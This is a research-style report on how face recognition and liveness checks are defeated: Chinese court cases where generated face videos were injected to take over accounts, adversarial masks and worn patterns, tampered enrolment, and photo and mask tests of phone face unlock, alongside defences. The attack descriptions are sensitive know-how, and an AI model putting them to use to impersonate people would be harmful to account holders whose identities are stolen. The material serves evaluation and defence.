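Criminals have exploited the weaknesses that researchers found. In October 2026, Chinese media reported a case from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in which two people entered other people's shopping accounts. According to 马, 于 and 王 (2026), in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* for China National Radio, the pair, surnamed Zhang and Wang, obtained phone numbers, profile photos and identity details through a foreign social media app. They generated videos of the victims nodding and blinking, and fed these to the shopping app in place of the camera's picture.

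The two sold the victims' delivery addresses and shopping cart contents, and passed identity checks for paying customers. The 法治日报 commentary *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026) put the number of accounts at nearly 30. The court ordered a public apology and 5,857 yuan in damages.

The attack defeated both an active liveness check and face matching, since the platform accepted the faces as the account holders'. The reports don't name the platform or the vendor of its face check, or give the number of failed attempts. It is also unclear whether the server examined the video for signs of a fake and missed them, which would call for a better detector, or hardly examined it at all, which would call for a better design.

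Other cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that passing face checks has become a cheap service. In Shanghai, two men received prison sentences for using face swaps to pass identity checks for other people at 90 yuan each, according to 上观新闻's *90元一次！“AI换脸”骗过人脸识别，两男子代证实名认证获刑* (2026). A seller at that price has to succeed often enough to make money, but the success rate can't be worked out from the price because only the seller knows the costs.

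A court in Jiaozhou, Shandong province, sentenced eight people over forged face verification videos. According to 荔枝新闻's *8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑 AI伪造人脸注册交友账号20元起卖* (2026), the group offered dating accounts for 20 yuan and up, registered with generated faces, and the investigation began in July 2025 when police found someone selling personal data online. The group defeated checks for opening accounts, so the case is weaker evidence about login, where the service already has a reference face and perhaps a familiar phone to compare with.

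Police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos for registering fake accounts and for scams, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). This may be the same case as the one in Jiaozhou, which is part of Qingdao. The figure is the number of videos made, not the number that passed a face check, and registering one account may have taken many videos.

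A case in Changsha is the only one of these with a reported theft from bank accounts. A university student used generated videos to pass face checks on payment platforms, working with fraud and money-laundering groups who stole more than 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026). A court sent the student to prison. Both OECD entries are AI-generated summaries of news reports, so their details need checking. Other defences may also have failed in Changsha, because thieves usually need a password or code as well as a passed face check to empty an account.

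The method was in use by 2020. In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai accused two people of using videos made from bought photos to pass a tax platform's face check and issue fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan. Between July 2020 and March 2021, three others sold a service for unblocking stolen WeChat accounts. They turned photos of the registered owners into videos with blinks and mouth movements, and earned between about 14,800 and 19,700 yuan each, according to 紫牛新闻's *AI变脸“复活”被封微信号* (2026). A court in Rugao convicted them in 2022. Their business ended shortly before Zhang and colleagues collected the apps for their study, but there is no evidence that it relied on the faults reported in that study.

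### Why the cases give no failure rate

The Hangzhou pair got into nearly 30 accounts, but the published facts don't establish how many attempts they made, so we can't calculate how often the platform's face check failed under attack. The platform would have stopped almost none of 30 attempts, but about 99% of 3,000.

The record of successful attacks is also incomplete. Police and courts see only the attacks that someone noticed and traced, and a victim whose address is sold may never find out. Criminals also look for the weakest service worth attacking, so their successes aren't a fair sample of products. A product that has never appeared in a court case may therefore be secure, be unattractive to criminals, or have escaped by chance.

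The cases do not show that Chinese products are worse than others. Face checks were more than ten times as common in the apps from Xiaomi's store as in those from Google Play, and attackers have more targets where more services use face checks.

Court cases also become public late. More than a year passed between the discovery that led to the Jiaozhou case and the report of the sentences, and the services may have replaced their liveness models several times in that period. The cases do show that people without a research laboratory have used injection to get past active checks in commercial use, and that they could make money from accounts of quite low value.

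### Defences on a phone the attacker controls

Device integrity checks look for signs of tampering with the app or the operating system. Zhang and colleagues found that a carefully modified operating system could evade the checks in every app they examined. The checks run on the same device they are meant to assess, so an attacker with full control of it can alter the checks or the information they receive. Google offers developers an integrity service for this purpose, but the study cites earlier work in which attackers bypassed such tools as well.

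Protected hardware can make the result much harder to forge, but an unmodified phone still doesn't guarantee a genuine picture. The *Q4 2025 App Threat Report* (2025) from Promon, a company that sells app protection, divides attacks on face recognition into those on the app, the system and the hardware. A software check may find nothing wrong if the attacker has tampered with the camera.

Integrity checks are still worth having because they make attacks more laborious and stop people who can only follow someone else's method. But a strict check will turn away some honest customers with old or unusual phones, a drawback vendors seldom mention. The operator is therefore tempted to loosen it, as with a liveness threshold.

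Signed capture deals with injection more directly. The camera, or protected hardware connected to it, signs each picture, and the server rejects any picture without a valid signature. The signing must happen somewhere the attacker can't reach. If ordinary app code does it, an attacker who controls the app can have false images signed too. The server also needs to check that the picture is fresh, or an attacker could submit an old one with a valid signature.

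In 2023 Zhang and colleagues described camera security as the weakest part of these systems, because most phones had no secure camera. In *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, 张 (2024) presented secure cameras on behalf of the industry alliance IIFAA as an answer to injected live video. Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, founded IIFAA with Huawei and others. The alliance reports that more than 1.6 billion devices use its technology, but that figure is for its identity platform as a whole, not for secure cameras.

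If the camera signs its images, an attacker who can't inject a fake video can play it on a screen in front of the camera, and the signature will be valid. Signing would still be an improvement, because the attacker would have to use a presentation attack, which many products handle better than injection.

Making the decision on the server prevents forged verdicts and stops the phone from choosing easier checks, provided the server also ties all the data to one attempt. It can't ensure that the images are genuine, and it may be impractical to do thoroughly. Zhang Xiaohan of Fudan University, who led the 2023 study, told 马 and colleagues that a service can hardly run complex detection on every request, and that low-end or modified phones can't protect the data they send. An operator might therefore save its most complex checks for new devices and large transfers, though this only works if it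 can recognise the risky requests.

After the 2023 study, most vendors combined better checks with restrictions on unfamiliar devices, analysis of unusual behaviour and a second proof of identity, such as a code. Few adopted secure cameras or the phone's own face unlock, although the study recommends face unlock wherever it meets the app's needs, as it often will for a bank's existing customers. Face unlock doesn't help a customer who has just bought a new phone. An attacker can claim to be that customer, so the bank's recovery process needs to be as strong as its normal login.

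A second factor limits the damage when the face check fails, as long as the face check can't be used to replace it. Some of the apps in the 2023 study let users change their payment password with a face check, so one successful attack could defeat both. In *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026), Wei Jiaqi, an expert at a Chinese security company, recommended a similar mix of defences and added that tests should include unknown methods and combinations of attacks. For a buyer, that means testing the finished app on a phone the testers control, with permission to alter anything the phone sends.

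## Worn patterns and tampered enrolment

A secure camera and careful server checks can establish that a picture is genuine and recent and shows a live person. The matching model must still identify that person, and someone standing at the camera can cause a false match. An attacker can wear something that raises their similarity score with a victim's face. Alternatively, an accomplice can enrol while wearing a pattern, so that anyone who later wears the same pattern matches the accomplice's stored face. Researchers have made both attacks work against commercial products. The second produced the highest success rates, but it needs an insider who can enrol a face.

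### How a pattern changes the score

Glasses, make-up or a new beard usually change a similarity score only slightly, but some worn patterns change it much more than their appearance would suggest. Suppose a product has a threshold of 0.60 and an attacker normally scores 0.20 against the victim. A suitable pattern might raise the score to 0.65, and the product would then accept the attacker even if nobody would confuse the two faces.

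Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, trace this to the model's reliance on a small part of the face. When they hid that part in pictures of different people, the similarity scores rose, because the model had lost much of what it uses to tell people apart. They think this also explains everyday mix-ups. Of the 73 users they surveyed, 35 said a product had at some point mistaken them for someone else, and 59 said one had failed to recognise them. Most respondents were young people around the university, and all were recalling past experience, so the survey doesn't give an error rate per attempt.

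Attackers usually can't see inside a commercial model, so they develop a pattern on open-source models and hope it also works on the product. It sometimes does, because models trained for the same task learn similar things. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, calls this transfer a central challenge. It also notes that flat accessories work less well on commercial systems and that liveness detection can catch them.

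Wearing a pattern is still a presentation attack, but it is hard for liveness detection to catch because the person at the camera is alive and can blink, turn and follow prompts. To stop the attack, the product has to detect that part of the face is false.

### Partial masks against services, phones and access systems

In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to overcome the limits of flat accessories with partial masks that had a three-dimensional shape as well as a pattern. They made each mask for one wearer and one victim. In a simulation, the shaped masks fooled one commercial matching service in 87% to 89% of cases, while flat patterns covering the same area fooled it in 11% to 43%, depending on the method.

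Volunteers then wore real masks in tests of 50 pairings of a wearer and a victim. The FaceID service in the table comes from Face++ and is unrelated to Apple's Face ID.

| Products tested | Part tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Face++ and Tencent | Matching | Average scores rose from 22, 9 and 24 to 82, 84 and 75 out of 100 |
| FaceID, SenseID, Tencent and Aliyun | Passive liveness detection | 46, 48, 41 and 48 of 50 masks passed |
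| Device S-1 | Whole system | 23 of 50 accepted |
| Devices S-2, S-3 and S-4 | Whole system | 6, 7 and 3 of 10 accepted |

The paper lists the results in random order within each group, so readers can't link them to vendors. For the matching services, it reports average scores instead of success rates, but these scores still allow a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues later used thresholds equivalent to 62 for Face++ and 40 for Tencent. An attempt with the average score would have passed at both thresholds, regardless of which result belongs to which vendor. It would have failed at 95, the threshold AWS suggests for identity checks.

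The liveness detection results look worse, with every service accepting at least 82% of the masks. Yang and colleagues report no baseline of genuine faces or simpler fakes for these services, so the masks may have been very convincing, or some services may have accepted nearly everything, as Li and colleagues found with one Chinese vendor's silent-video check. Yang and colleagues also left out active checks.

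The four devices provide better evidence, because a mask had to pass both matching and liveness detection. Two were popular phones with colour and depth cameras, and two were access-control systems that also had infrared cameras. All four accepted at least three masks, so the extra sensors did not reliably stop the attack. On S-1, 33 of the 50 masks matched the victim closely enough, and liveness detection stopped ten of those but passed the other 23.

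The study doesn't identify which devices were phones. S-1 let the researchers load many victims at once and read the scores, which suggests it was an access-control system. Ten attempts per device are too few to rank them. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and seven in ten with about 40% to 89%.

These masks take considerable work. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) observes that physical attacks on face recognition often need equipment, fabrication or calculations specific to one identity. An attacker targeting thousands of bank accounts would probably prefer injection, while a partial mask is more plausible against one valuable phone or door.

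### A pattern in the stored face

Chen and colleagues moved the start of the attack to enrolment. An insider, meaning someone entitled to enrol, wears a pattern while the product records the reference face. The stored numbers then largely represent the pattern. When someone else wears a copy of the pattern, the product finds the two patterned faces similar.

Impersonation is easier when the pattern is also present at enrolment, because the attacker then influences both the reference and the face compared with it. With an ordinary victim, the pattern has to make the wearer's face resemble a reference that the attacker can't change. In a simulation, patterns developed on one open-source model and tried on five others succeeded in 24% to 69% of cases when worn only at login, and in 98% to 100% when present at both enrolment and login. The attack doesn't require pictures of the people who will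 wear the pattern, so it can work for someone the insider has never met.

In the paper's example, a student enrols a disguised face at a university and sells copies of the pattern. This is possible because many operators let people upload or replace their own photo, for instance when their appearance changes.

The need for an insider limits the threat, since an insider can often already let someone in by holding a door open or lending a card. A tampered enrolment also lets the insider admit many people at any hour without being there, but the log records every entry under the insider's name. The attack matters most where the face check is supposed to stop people from sharing access, such as at a secure laboratory or in an app that checks whether the registered delivery driver is the one working. It matters much less for a product with only one user, who doesn't want to let anyone else in.

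### Results from five cloud services

For the cloud services, five volunteers played insiders and five others wore copies of the insiders' patterns, giving 25 pairings. The researchers enrolled insiders using either a digitally altered picture or a photograph of the insider wearing the pattern. The other five always appeared in person. An attempt succeeded if the score exceeded the vendor's threshold.

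| Service | Threshold | Average score, photographed insider | Accepted, uploaded picture | Accepted, photographed insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.93 | 0.91 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Tencent | 0.40 | 0.38 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Alibaba | 0.61 | 0.75 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| ArcSoft | 0.80 | 0.93 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Face++ | 0.62 | 0.89 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |

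Huawei's service resisted most of these attacks, while ArcSoft's and Face++'s accepted nearly all of them. Differences this large are probably real, because every service faced the same 25 pairings. The difference between Huawei and Tencent is less certain, although in a larger simulation with 500 faces, attacks also succeeded less often against Huawei (19%) than against Tencent (43%).

Chen and colleagues suggest that Huawei and Tencent may use more robust models or some way of detecting such attacks. The margin seems narrow, however, as both average scores were only 0.02 below the threshold. An operator who lowered the threshold slightly to reject fewer genuine users might let in many more attackers. The vendors use different scales, so a gap of 0.02 may mean more at Huawei than at Tencent.

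Alibaba's average score was well above its threshold, but 11 of the 25 attempts failed. Some of these may be cases where the service found no face in the picture, which the researchers counted as failures. In a separate test, Alibaba's face detector missed between 6% and 20% of the patterned faces. Such misses protect the service by accident, and a vendor could remove that protection by improving its face detector.

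All five vendors claimed false positive rates below 0.1%, but such rates measure only how often undisguised strangers are accepted. The paper describes no liveness check for the five services, so the results measure face matching alone. An app that added good liveness detection might have done better.

### Three terminals, with and without face masks

Chen and colleagues also tested access-control terminals from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, all of which had liveness detection. They enrolled five disguised faces on each terminal, and five other volunteers then tried to get in with copies of the patterns. An attempt counted only if the terminal identified the wearer as the insider with the same pattern. The volunteers repeated the test wearing ordinary face masks as well, because the vendors advertised that their terminals could recognise people in masks.

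| Terminal | Pattern only | Pattern and face mask |
|---|---|---|
| D-1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| D-2 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| D-3 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

A face mask hides the mouth, the chin and much of the cheeks, so a terminal that accepts masked faces has less to compare. When an attacker wears one, it hides features that would have counted against a match, and the pattern makes up more of what the terminal can see. Accepting masked faces is convenient in a hospital or during an epidemic, but it helped the attackers get past all three terminals every time.

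In the paper's main text, terminals D-1, D-2 and D-3 are from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, respectively, but in its appendix they are from Hikvision, MoreDian and SenseTime. The table is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between these vendors.

The paper's result for D-1 also contains a misprint. Both the table and the text give 42% for 13 successes in 25, which is 52%. The count is more likely to be right, because 42% of 25 would be 10.5 successes.

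The volunteers at the terminals could adjust the pattern up to three times before an attempt counted as a failure. The success rates are therefore per pairing, and the rate for a single try would be lower. If each wearer had three independent tries, a 20% success rate per pairing would correspond to about 7% per try. Allowing retries is realistic for an unattended door, where nobody stops a person from trying again. A terminal that locks after one or two failures would resist the attack better than the table suggests.

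### How much 25 pairings can show

The result for D-3 shows how uncertain these rates are. With *p̂* for the observed success rate, *n* for the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 successes in 25, *p̂* is 0.20 and the formula becomes (0.277 ± 0.175) / 1.154, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%.

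Even this range is too narrow because, as in the laboratory tests, the attempts were not independent. The 25 pairings involved only five insiders and five wearers. The paper doesn't break the successes down by insider or wearer, so all five could have come from one insider's pattern. In that extreme case, the evidence would amount to one success in five, with a range of about 4% to 62%.

A perfect score has the same problem. If 25 independent attempts all succeeded, the true success rate would be at least 89%, with 95% confidence. If those attempts provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the lower limit would fall to 55%, which is still alarming for a locked door. We can be more confident that face masks make this attack much easier than we can be in any single percentage, because masks raised the success rate on both terminals where it could rise.

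The evidence on lighting and camera angle is weaker. Chen and colleagues report success rates above 95% in dim and bright light and above 85% across a range of angles. But for these tests they pasted photographed patterns onto pictures of volunteers and changed the brightness or angle with software. This leaves out glare, camera noise and other effects of real changes in lighting.

### Enrolling a face that matches several people

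A related attack removes the need for a disguise at login. In the design tested in *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an insider wears a pattern during enrolment that moves the stored face towards the faces of chosen outsiders. The stored face becomes an average that is similar enough to all of them. The outsiders can then log in with bare faces, so a guard at the door would see nothing odd, and the insider can also log in normally.

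However, the attackers need pictures of the outsiders in advance, and the attack succeeds less often when one average face has to match more of them. With 20 volunteers, the attack on Face++ succeeded in 87% of cases with one outsider and 41% with two. On ArcSoft the rates were 86% and 47%. With three or more, success fell to 2% or less. The study counted a case with two outsiders as successful only if the product accepted both.

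Wu and colleagues also changed the actual lighting. Their attack's success rate stayed above 80% in ordinary indoor light but dropped to nearly 10% in the brightest setting. Their attack differs from Chen and colleagues', but the drop is a reason to doubt lighting results from edited pictures.

Both studies found that the versions of Face++ and ArcSoft they tested were vulnerable to tampered enrolment. Together they are stronger evidence than either study alone, but neither independently replicates the other, because the attacks differ and both teams included researchers at Zhejiang University.

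Face morphing, in which the attacker enrols a picture blended from several people's faces, achieves a similar result without a worn pattern. According to Wu and colleagues, morphs can fool human experts as well as machines. The attacker has to get a digital picture into the system, so the attack suits services that accept uploaded photos. It works less well as more people are added to the blend. A product that takes the enrolment picture itself, with a camera the operator controls, removes the easiest opportunity for the attack.

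Some products also check for signs of morphing. *Ghost Attack*, published in October 2026, reports an optical attack that evaded face matching, morph detection and presentation attack detection at the same time. The attacker alters the scene between the camera and the face, which leaves nothing on the skin to detect. The experiments used open-source models and pictures of pictures, so they don't show that the attack would work on a living person in front of a commercial product.

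### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work shows that patterns can still mislead commercial systems, but it is narrower than the studies from 2023 and 2024. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, replaced the worn item with projected light. They photographed ten faces under the light and submitted one picture of each to three face-matching services. The average similarity to the target was about 70 at Face++, 81 at Baidu and 46 at Tencent.

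If the scales are the same as in the enrolment study, the average scores for Face++ and Tencent were above those vendors' thresholds, though some of the ten pictures may have scored below them. Five of the ten faces were dummies or masks, which liveness detection should reject, but the study didn't test liveness detection on any of them. Several team members work at a Chinese consumer lender, so at least one company that might rely on face checks has looked into the problem.

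*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of a worn pattern designed to stop a commercial face recognition camera from recognising an enrolled user. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each of two versions of the pattern. One version prevented recognition in 48% of attempts and the other in 56%, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier methods. Blank and random patterns did not prevent recognition, so the effect did not come simply from covering part of the face.

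An enrolled employee who used this attack would be locked out, and nobody would gain access. Avoiding recognition is also easier than impersonation, because any wrong result is enough, whereas an impersonator needs a particular one. The study still shows that a pattern developed on open-source models could work on a recent commercial camera whose internals the researchers couldn't inspect. On Face++, by contrast, the average similarity to the user's own face remained at 0.76 to 0.78, above the threshold in the enrolment study, so it would probably still have recognised most of the users.

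*Face De-Identification*, from July 2026, still cites the results of Yang and colleagues as evidence that shaped masks can get past commercial liveness detection, phones and access systems. Those results are now more than three years old, and vendors may have retrained their models several times since. They give buyers a reason to ask for a current test with partial masks on live wearers, because a vendor's results for photos and full masks don't show how well its system resists partial ones.

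### Defences at enrolment and at the door

Tampered enrolment is best stopped during enrolment, since a single bad reference can admit many people. Chen and colleagues recommend rejecting poor pictures, requiring a liveness check when someone registers in person, and scanning pictures for patterns. Their list does not include having staff watch people enrol, which may be the most useful measure because staff can apply a simple rule that nobody enrols with anything unusual on their face.

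Supervised enrolment seems to be rare at present. In a survey of 52 users by Wu and colleagues, about 85% said nobody had supervised their enrolment, and just over half had at some point enrolled by uploading a photo. The researchers warn that a guard might not recognise the attack even while watching. This is a fair concern if the guard has no instructions, but much less so if the guard must have users remove everything from their faces. Supervision also doesn't help with uploaded photos, which someone would have to inspect before the product accepted them.

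Operators can also check faces already enrolled. If a product keeps the enrolment pictures, staff can look through them for anything stuck to or covering a face. Some products keep only the lists of numbers, for privacy, and then asking everyone to enrol again under supervision may be the only way to be sure.

Automatic detection of patterns is less dependable. Wu and colleagues tried existing detection methods on an open-source model, and their attack with one outsider still succeeded in 79% of cases. The methods came from general image recognition, so a detector built for faces might do better. A product that advertises only one kind of detector is still open to other kinds of attack. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that an operator may not know in advance which kind to expect, and call for defences that cover worn fakes, small changes to images and synthetic faces together.

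Chen and colleagues advise asking people to remove face masks at login. This is easy to do, and the terminal results support it strongly, but it would not have been enough on its own, since one terminal accepted all 25 patterned faces without masks. A buyer can ask whether the operator can switch off recognition of masked faces, and whether the product applies a stricter threshold to them. Chen and colleagues also recommend a second factor, such as a PIN, and monitoring for unusual attempts. A PIN stops an outsider who has only copied someone's face, but an insider who is selling access can sell the PIN too. Monitoring is more useful against such an insider, for example through an alert when one employee seems to enter twice without leaving.

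Making the matching model more robust is harder. Raising the threshold reduces successful attacks, but when Wu and colleagues raised it far enough on one open-source model, the model rejected nearly 40% of genuine users. Chen and colleagues retrained a model to tell patterned faces apart. At first, both the attack scores and the model's accuracy on ordinary faces fell. As training continued, the accuracy collapsed and the attack scores rose again. Combining several different models, which Wu and colleagues suggest, seems more promising because a pattern would have to fool all of them at once. NIST found that combined algorithms detect more fakes than any single one, which supports the idea, although NIST was testing liveness detection rather than matching.

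Chen and colleagues reported their findings and suggestions to the affected vendors, but their paper includes no replies and no retest. Leonenkova and colleagues also informed the maker of the camera, and say they did not test proprietary defences. Microsoft publicly confirmed the behaviour described in *Red Bleed*, an attack that uses infrared images against its Windows Hello face sign-in. Someone considering one of the services or terminals in the enrolment study should ask the vendor what it changed after the report, and whether anyone outside the company has since tried to enrol a patterned face.

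## Phones and laptops unlocked by face

Many phones can be unlocked with a photo of the owner, which takes much less skill to produce than a worn pattern. When consumer organisations in Britain and the Netherlands tried this, about two-thirds of the models unlocked. Phones that resist photos are fairly easy to find, but a test from August 2026 suggests that a good mask still unlocks many of them.

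### Photo tests by two consumer organisations

Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that a printed photo unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that Which?, a British consumer organisation, had tested since October 2022. In July 2026 the Dutch Consumentenbond reported that a photo unlocked 92 of 133 phones (69%), according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026).

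Which? counts every phone it has tested since October 2022, including models that shops may no longer sell, while the Consumentenbond counts only phones tested since June 2023 that were still on sale. The Consumentenbond's figure is therefore a better guide to what a buyer would have found in a shop this summer. Both organisations count a rarely sold model as much as a bestseller, so neither figure is the share of all phones in use that a photo can unlock. The results are also not independent, because the OnePlus 15 and at least one phone in Samsung's Galaxy S25 range failed both tests, and the two samples probably share many other models.

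Both organisations found lower failure rates in earlier tests. In the Consumentenbond's tests three years ago, 43% of phones failed. In its 2019 tests, 42 of 110 phones (38%) failed, according to Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo*. In an earlier Which? round, a photo fooled 19 of 48 phones (40%), according to its *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*.

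Which? found that 53% of the phones it tested failed in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Speight calls the last change a 13% improvement, but that is the relative decrease, and the rate fell by nine percentage points. Which? has tested about 60 phones a year on average, so nine points is only five or six phones, and a slightly different choice of models could have produced the same drop. The 19-point rise in 2024 is harder to explain that way.

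The failure rate could have risen without any particular phone getting worse, if makers added face unlock to more of their cheap phones or the organisations tested more of those. In the earlier Which? round, most of the phones that failed were cheaper or mid-range, according to Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed UK consumer groups freaks out*. But the Samsung S25 Ultra, at €1,250, and a €1,300 phone from Oppo both failed the Dutch test.

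Apple and Google were the only makers whose phones all passed the Dutch test. Which? also names Apple's Face ID and Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 as secure against photos, along with Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and the depth-sensing systems on some "Pro" models from makers such as Honor. The Pixels use an ordinary colour camera, so good enough software can reject a printed photo without a depth camera.

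Buyers should check the exact model, because a brand's record can change quickly. Samsung's S25 range failed the Which? test, and the S26 series passed a year later. OnePlus phones rejected the photos in the 2019 Dutch test, but several recent ones, including the OnePlus 13 and 15, failed the Which? test.

### Warnings and the makers' defence

Most phones with weak face unlock display a warning that it is less secure than a PIN or password, according to the Consumentenbond. Which? considers a warning adequate only if the main setup process states clearly that a photo or a similar-looking person could unlock the phone. By that standard, Xiaomi gave adequate warnings on 26 vulnerable phones, while Motorola and OnePlus together sold 27 vulnerable models without an adequate warning.

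The makers mostly reply that face unlock is a convenience feature. Honor said that 2D face recognition has technical limits and that it doesn't intend the feature for sensitive transactions. Motorola said that its phones ask for a code after four hours without use, though Android requires this of all phones with weaker face unlock. Fairphone said that its phones use a "Class 1" system, which Android does not allow in financial apps.

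This defence is fair for payments. Most UK banking apps and Google Wallet don't accept weak face unlock, according to Speight, and Google told reporters that contactless payments above £45 need the strongest class. But a thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages and send email from the owner's account, which is often enough to reset passwords for other services.

### Android's three classes

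Android sorts face and fingerprint systems into three classes. Google publishes Android's code and its requirements for phone makers through the Android Open Source Project. The project's compatibility rules contain the current limits, and its *Biometrics* lists what each class may unlock.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted, all kinds together | Up to 30% | Up to 20% | Up to 7% |
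| Simpler fakes (Level A) | Up to 30% | Up to 20% | Up to 7% |
| Harder fakes (Level B) | Up to 40% | Up to 30% | Up to 20% |
| Any one kind of fake | Up to 40% | Up to 40% | Up to 40% |
| What it may unlock | Lock screen | Lock screen and apps that accept this class | Lock screen, apps and the cryptographic keys apps store on the phone |
| PIN, pattern or password needed | At least every 24 hours | At least every 24 hours | At least every 72 hours |

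Classes 2 and 3, unlike Class 1, must also protect the route from the camera to the decision, so that an attacker who controls the operating system can't inject a false picture. An app that relies on Class 3 therefore gets better protection against injection as well as against photos and masks.

All three classes must accept fewer than 1 in 50,000 undisguised strangers. The percentages in the table cover fakes instead. They are spoof acceptance rates, Android's near-equivalent of IAPAR. The tester enrols at least ten people and makes at least ten attempts with fakes of each, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*. With *E* for the number of people, *U* for the attempts per person and *Sᵢ* for the successful attempts on person *i*, the rate is:

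$$\text{SAR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{E} S_i}{U \times E} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a photo unlocks a phone every time for three of the ten people and never for the other seven. The photos succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, or 30%, so the phone qualifies for Class 1 as far as photos are concerned. But the face lock gives those three people no protection against a photo, and a consumer laboratory that happened to test with one of them would be right to fail the phone.

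Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of unlocking a phone. Class 1 and 2 phones must ask for a PIN or similar after three failures, but if each photo has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three works is about 66%.

A phone can fail a photo test and still comply with Android's rules, but one that opens for nearly every photo of nearly everyone would not meet even the Class 1 requirements. The published consumer results show only whether a photo fooled each phone, so outsiders can't tell how many of the phones that failed also broke the rules. Android has required makers to measure the spoof rate of Class 1 systems only since Android 13, released in 2022. If the rate is above 7%, the maker must also tell users about the risk.

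### How strict the limits are

Android's testers first find the way of presenting each fake that fools the phone most reliably, and then measure how often it succeeds when presented that way. A photo that unlocks the phone in 7% of attempts in this test may succeed much less often when a thief holds it up casually.

The minimum test is small. If seven of 100 spoofing attempts succeed, the phone just meets the Class 3 limit, but its true rate of successful spoofs could be from about 3% to 14%, even if the attempts were independent.

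Biometrics specialists objected when Google set the 7% limit, arguing that a class called "strong" should accept closer to 1% of fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. Their case is stronger because the rules let Class 3 phones allow up to 20 failed attempts before asking for a PIN. At 7% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, and makers can set a lower limit on them. Many Class 3 phones may also accept well under 7% of fakes. The Pixels' record at Which? suggests that Google's do, at least for photos.

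*Facial Recognition Research* (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022) reports an independent test by IOActive, an American security company, that used Android's measure. The researchers tested phones from Samsung, OnePlus, Nokia, Xiaomi and Vivo, all with ordinary colour cameras. Five people enrolled on each phone, and the researchers made 20 attempts with fakes of each person, using flat pictures and three-dimensional masks. For each combination of phone and person, they recorded whether a flat picture unlocked the phone reliably, occasionally or never. In a separate test, pairs of similar-looking people tried to unlock each other's phones.

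Every phone could be unlocked with a fake of at least one of the five people. The phones ran Android 10 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the test design is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on whose face the tester enrols. Gonzalez and Moles saw hints of a difference between ethnic groups but tested far too few people to confirm one. If a laboratory uses photos of only one or two people, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a phone that rejects those photos might accept photos of someone else.

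### Masks that opened phones that had rejected photos

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, tested realistic masks against phones and tablets in August 2026. They used three popular models from each of four mainstream makers, whose names they withheld. A user enrolled their face on each device, and someone else wearing a mask of that user then tried to unlock it.

Flat fakes failed on the devices, but the masks succeeded in 64.17% of attempts on average. Mask success rates were 36.67%, 63.33% and 83.33% for the three phone makers and 73.33% for the tablet maker.

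The number of attempts behind these rates is unclear. The paper gives 30 per device, which would mean 90 per maker, but all four rates are exact thirtieths, such as 11/30 and 25/30. With 90 attempts per maker, this would happen by chance only about once in 81 times, so the researchers may have made 30 attempts per maker. With 30 attempts, the plausible ranges are about 22% to 54% for the most resistant maker and 66% to 93% for the least resistant. These don't overlap, so the difference between the two makers is probably real, at least for these masks.

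Chen, Lyu and colleagues developed a rival defence that uses radio and sound waves to distinguish skin from mask materials, and their work looks more valuable if masks are a serious threat. Their system was 93.25% accurate on people it had not seen before, or wrong about once in 15 times, so it is not ready to replace what phones use now. Their finding about masks is still believable, because partial masks fooled two popular phones with depth cameras in the earlier study by Yang and colleagues.

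Each custom mask cost about $2,000. Few thieves would spend that on a phone stolen at random, especially if the owner can erase it remotely before the mask is ready. The attack is a more realistic threat to someone whose phone holds valuable secrets or gives access to a company's systems.

### Why flat fakes failed in one test and not the others

The mask study appears to contradict the consumer tests. If 64% of phones accept a photo, the chance that twelve phones picked at random would all reject one is about 1 in 200,000. Either the twelve models differed greatly from the phones in the consumer tests, or the researchers tested them differently.

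The choice of models is the most likely explanation. The consumer organisations test many budget and mid-range phones, while the researchers' sample of popular devices from mainstream makers may include more flagships, some with depth or infrared cameras. Nobody outside the team can check this because the makers are anonymous. The researchers may also have put less effort into the flat fakes because they were studying masks. A photo that fails in one position may work in another, so Android has testers look for the most effective presentation before they start counting results.

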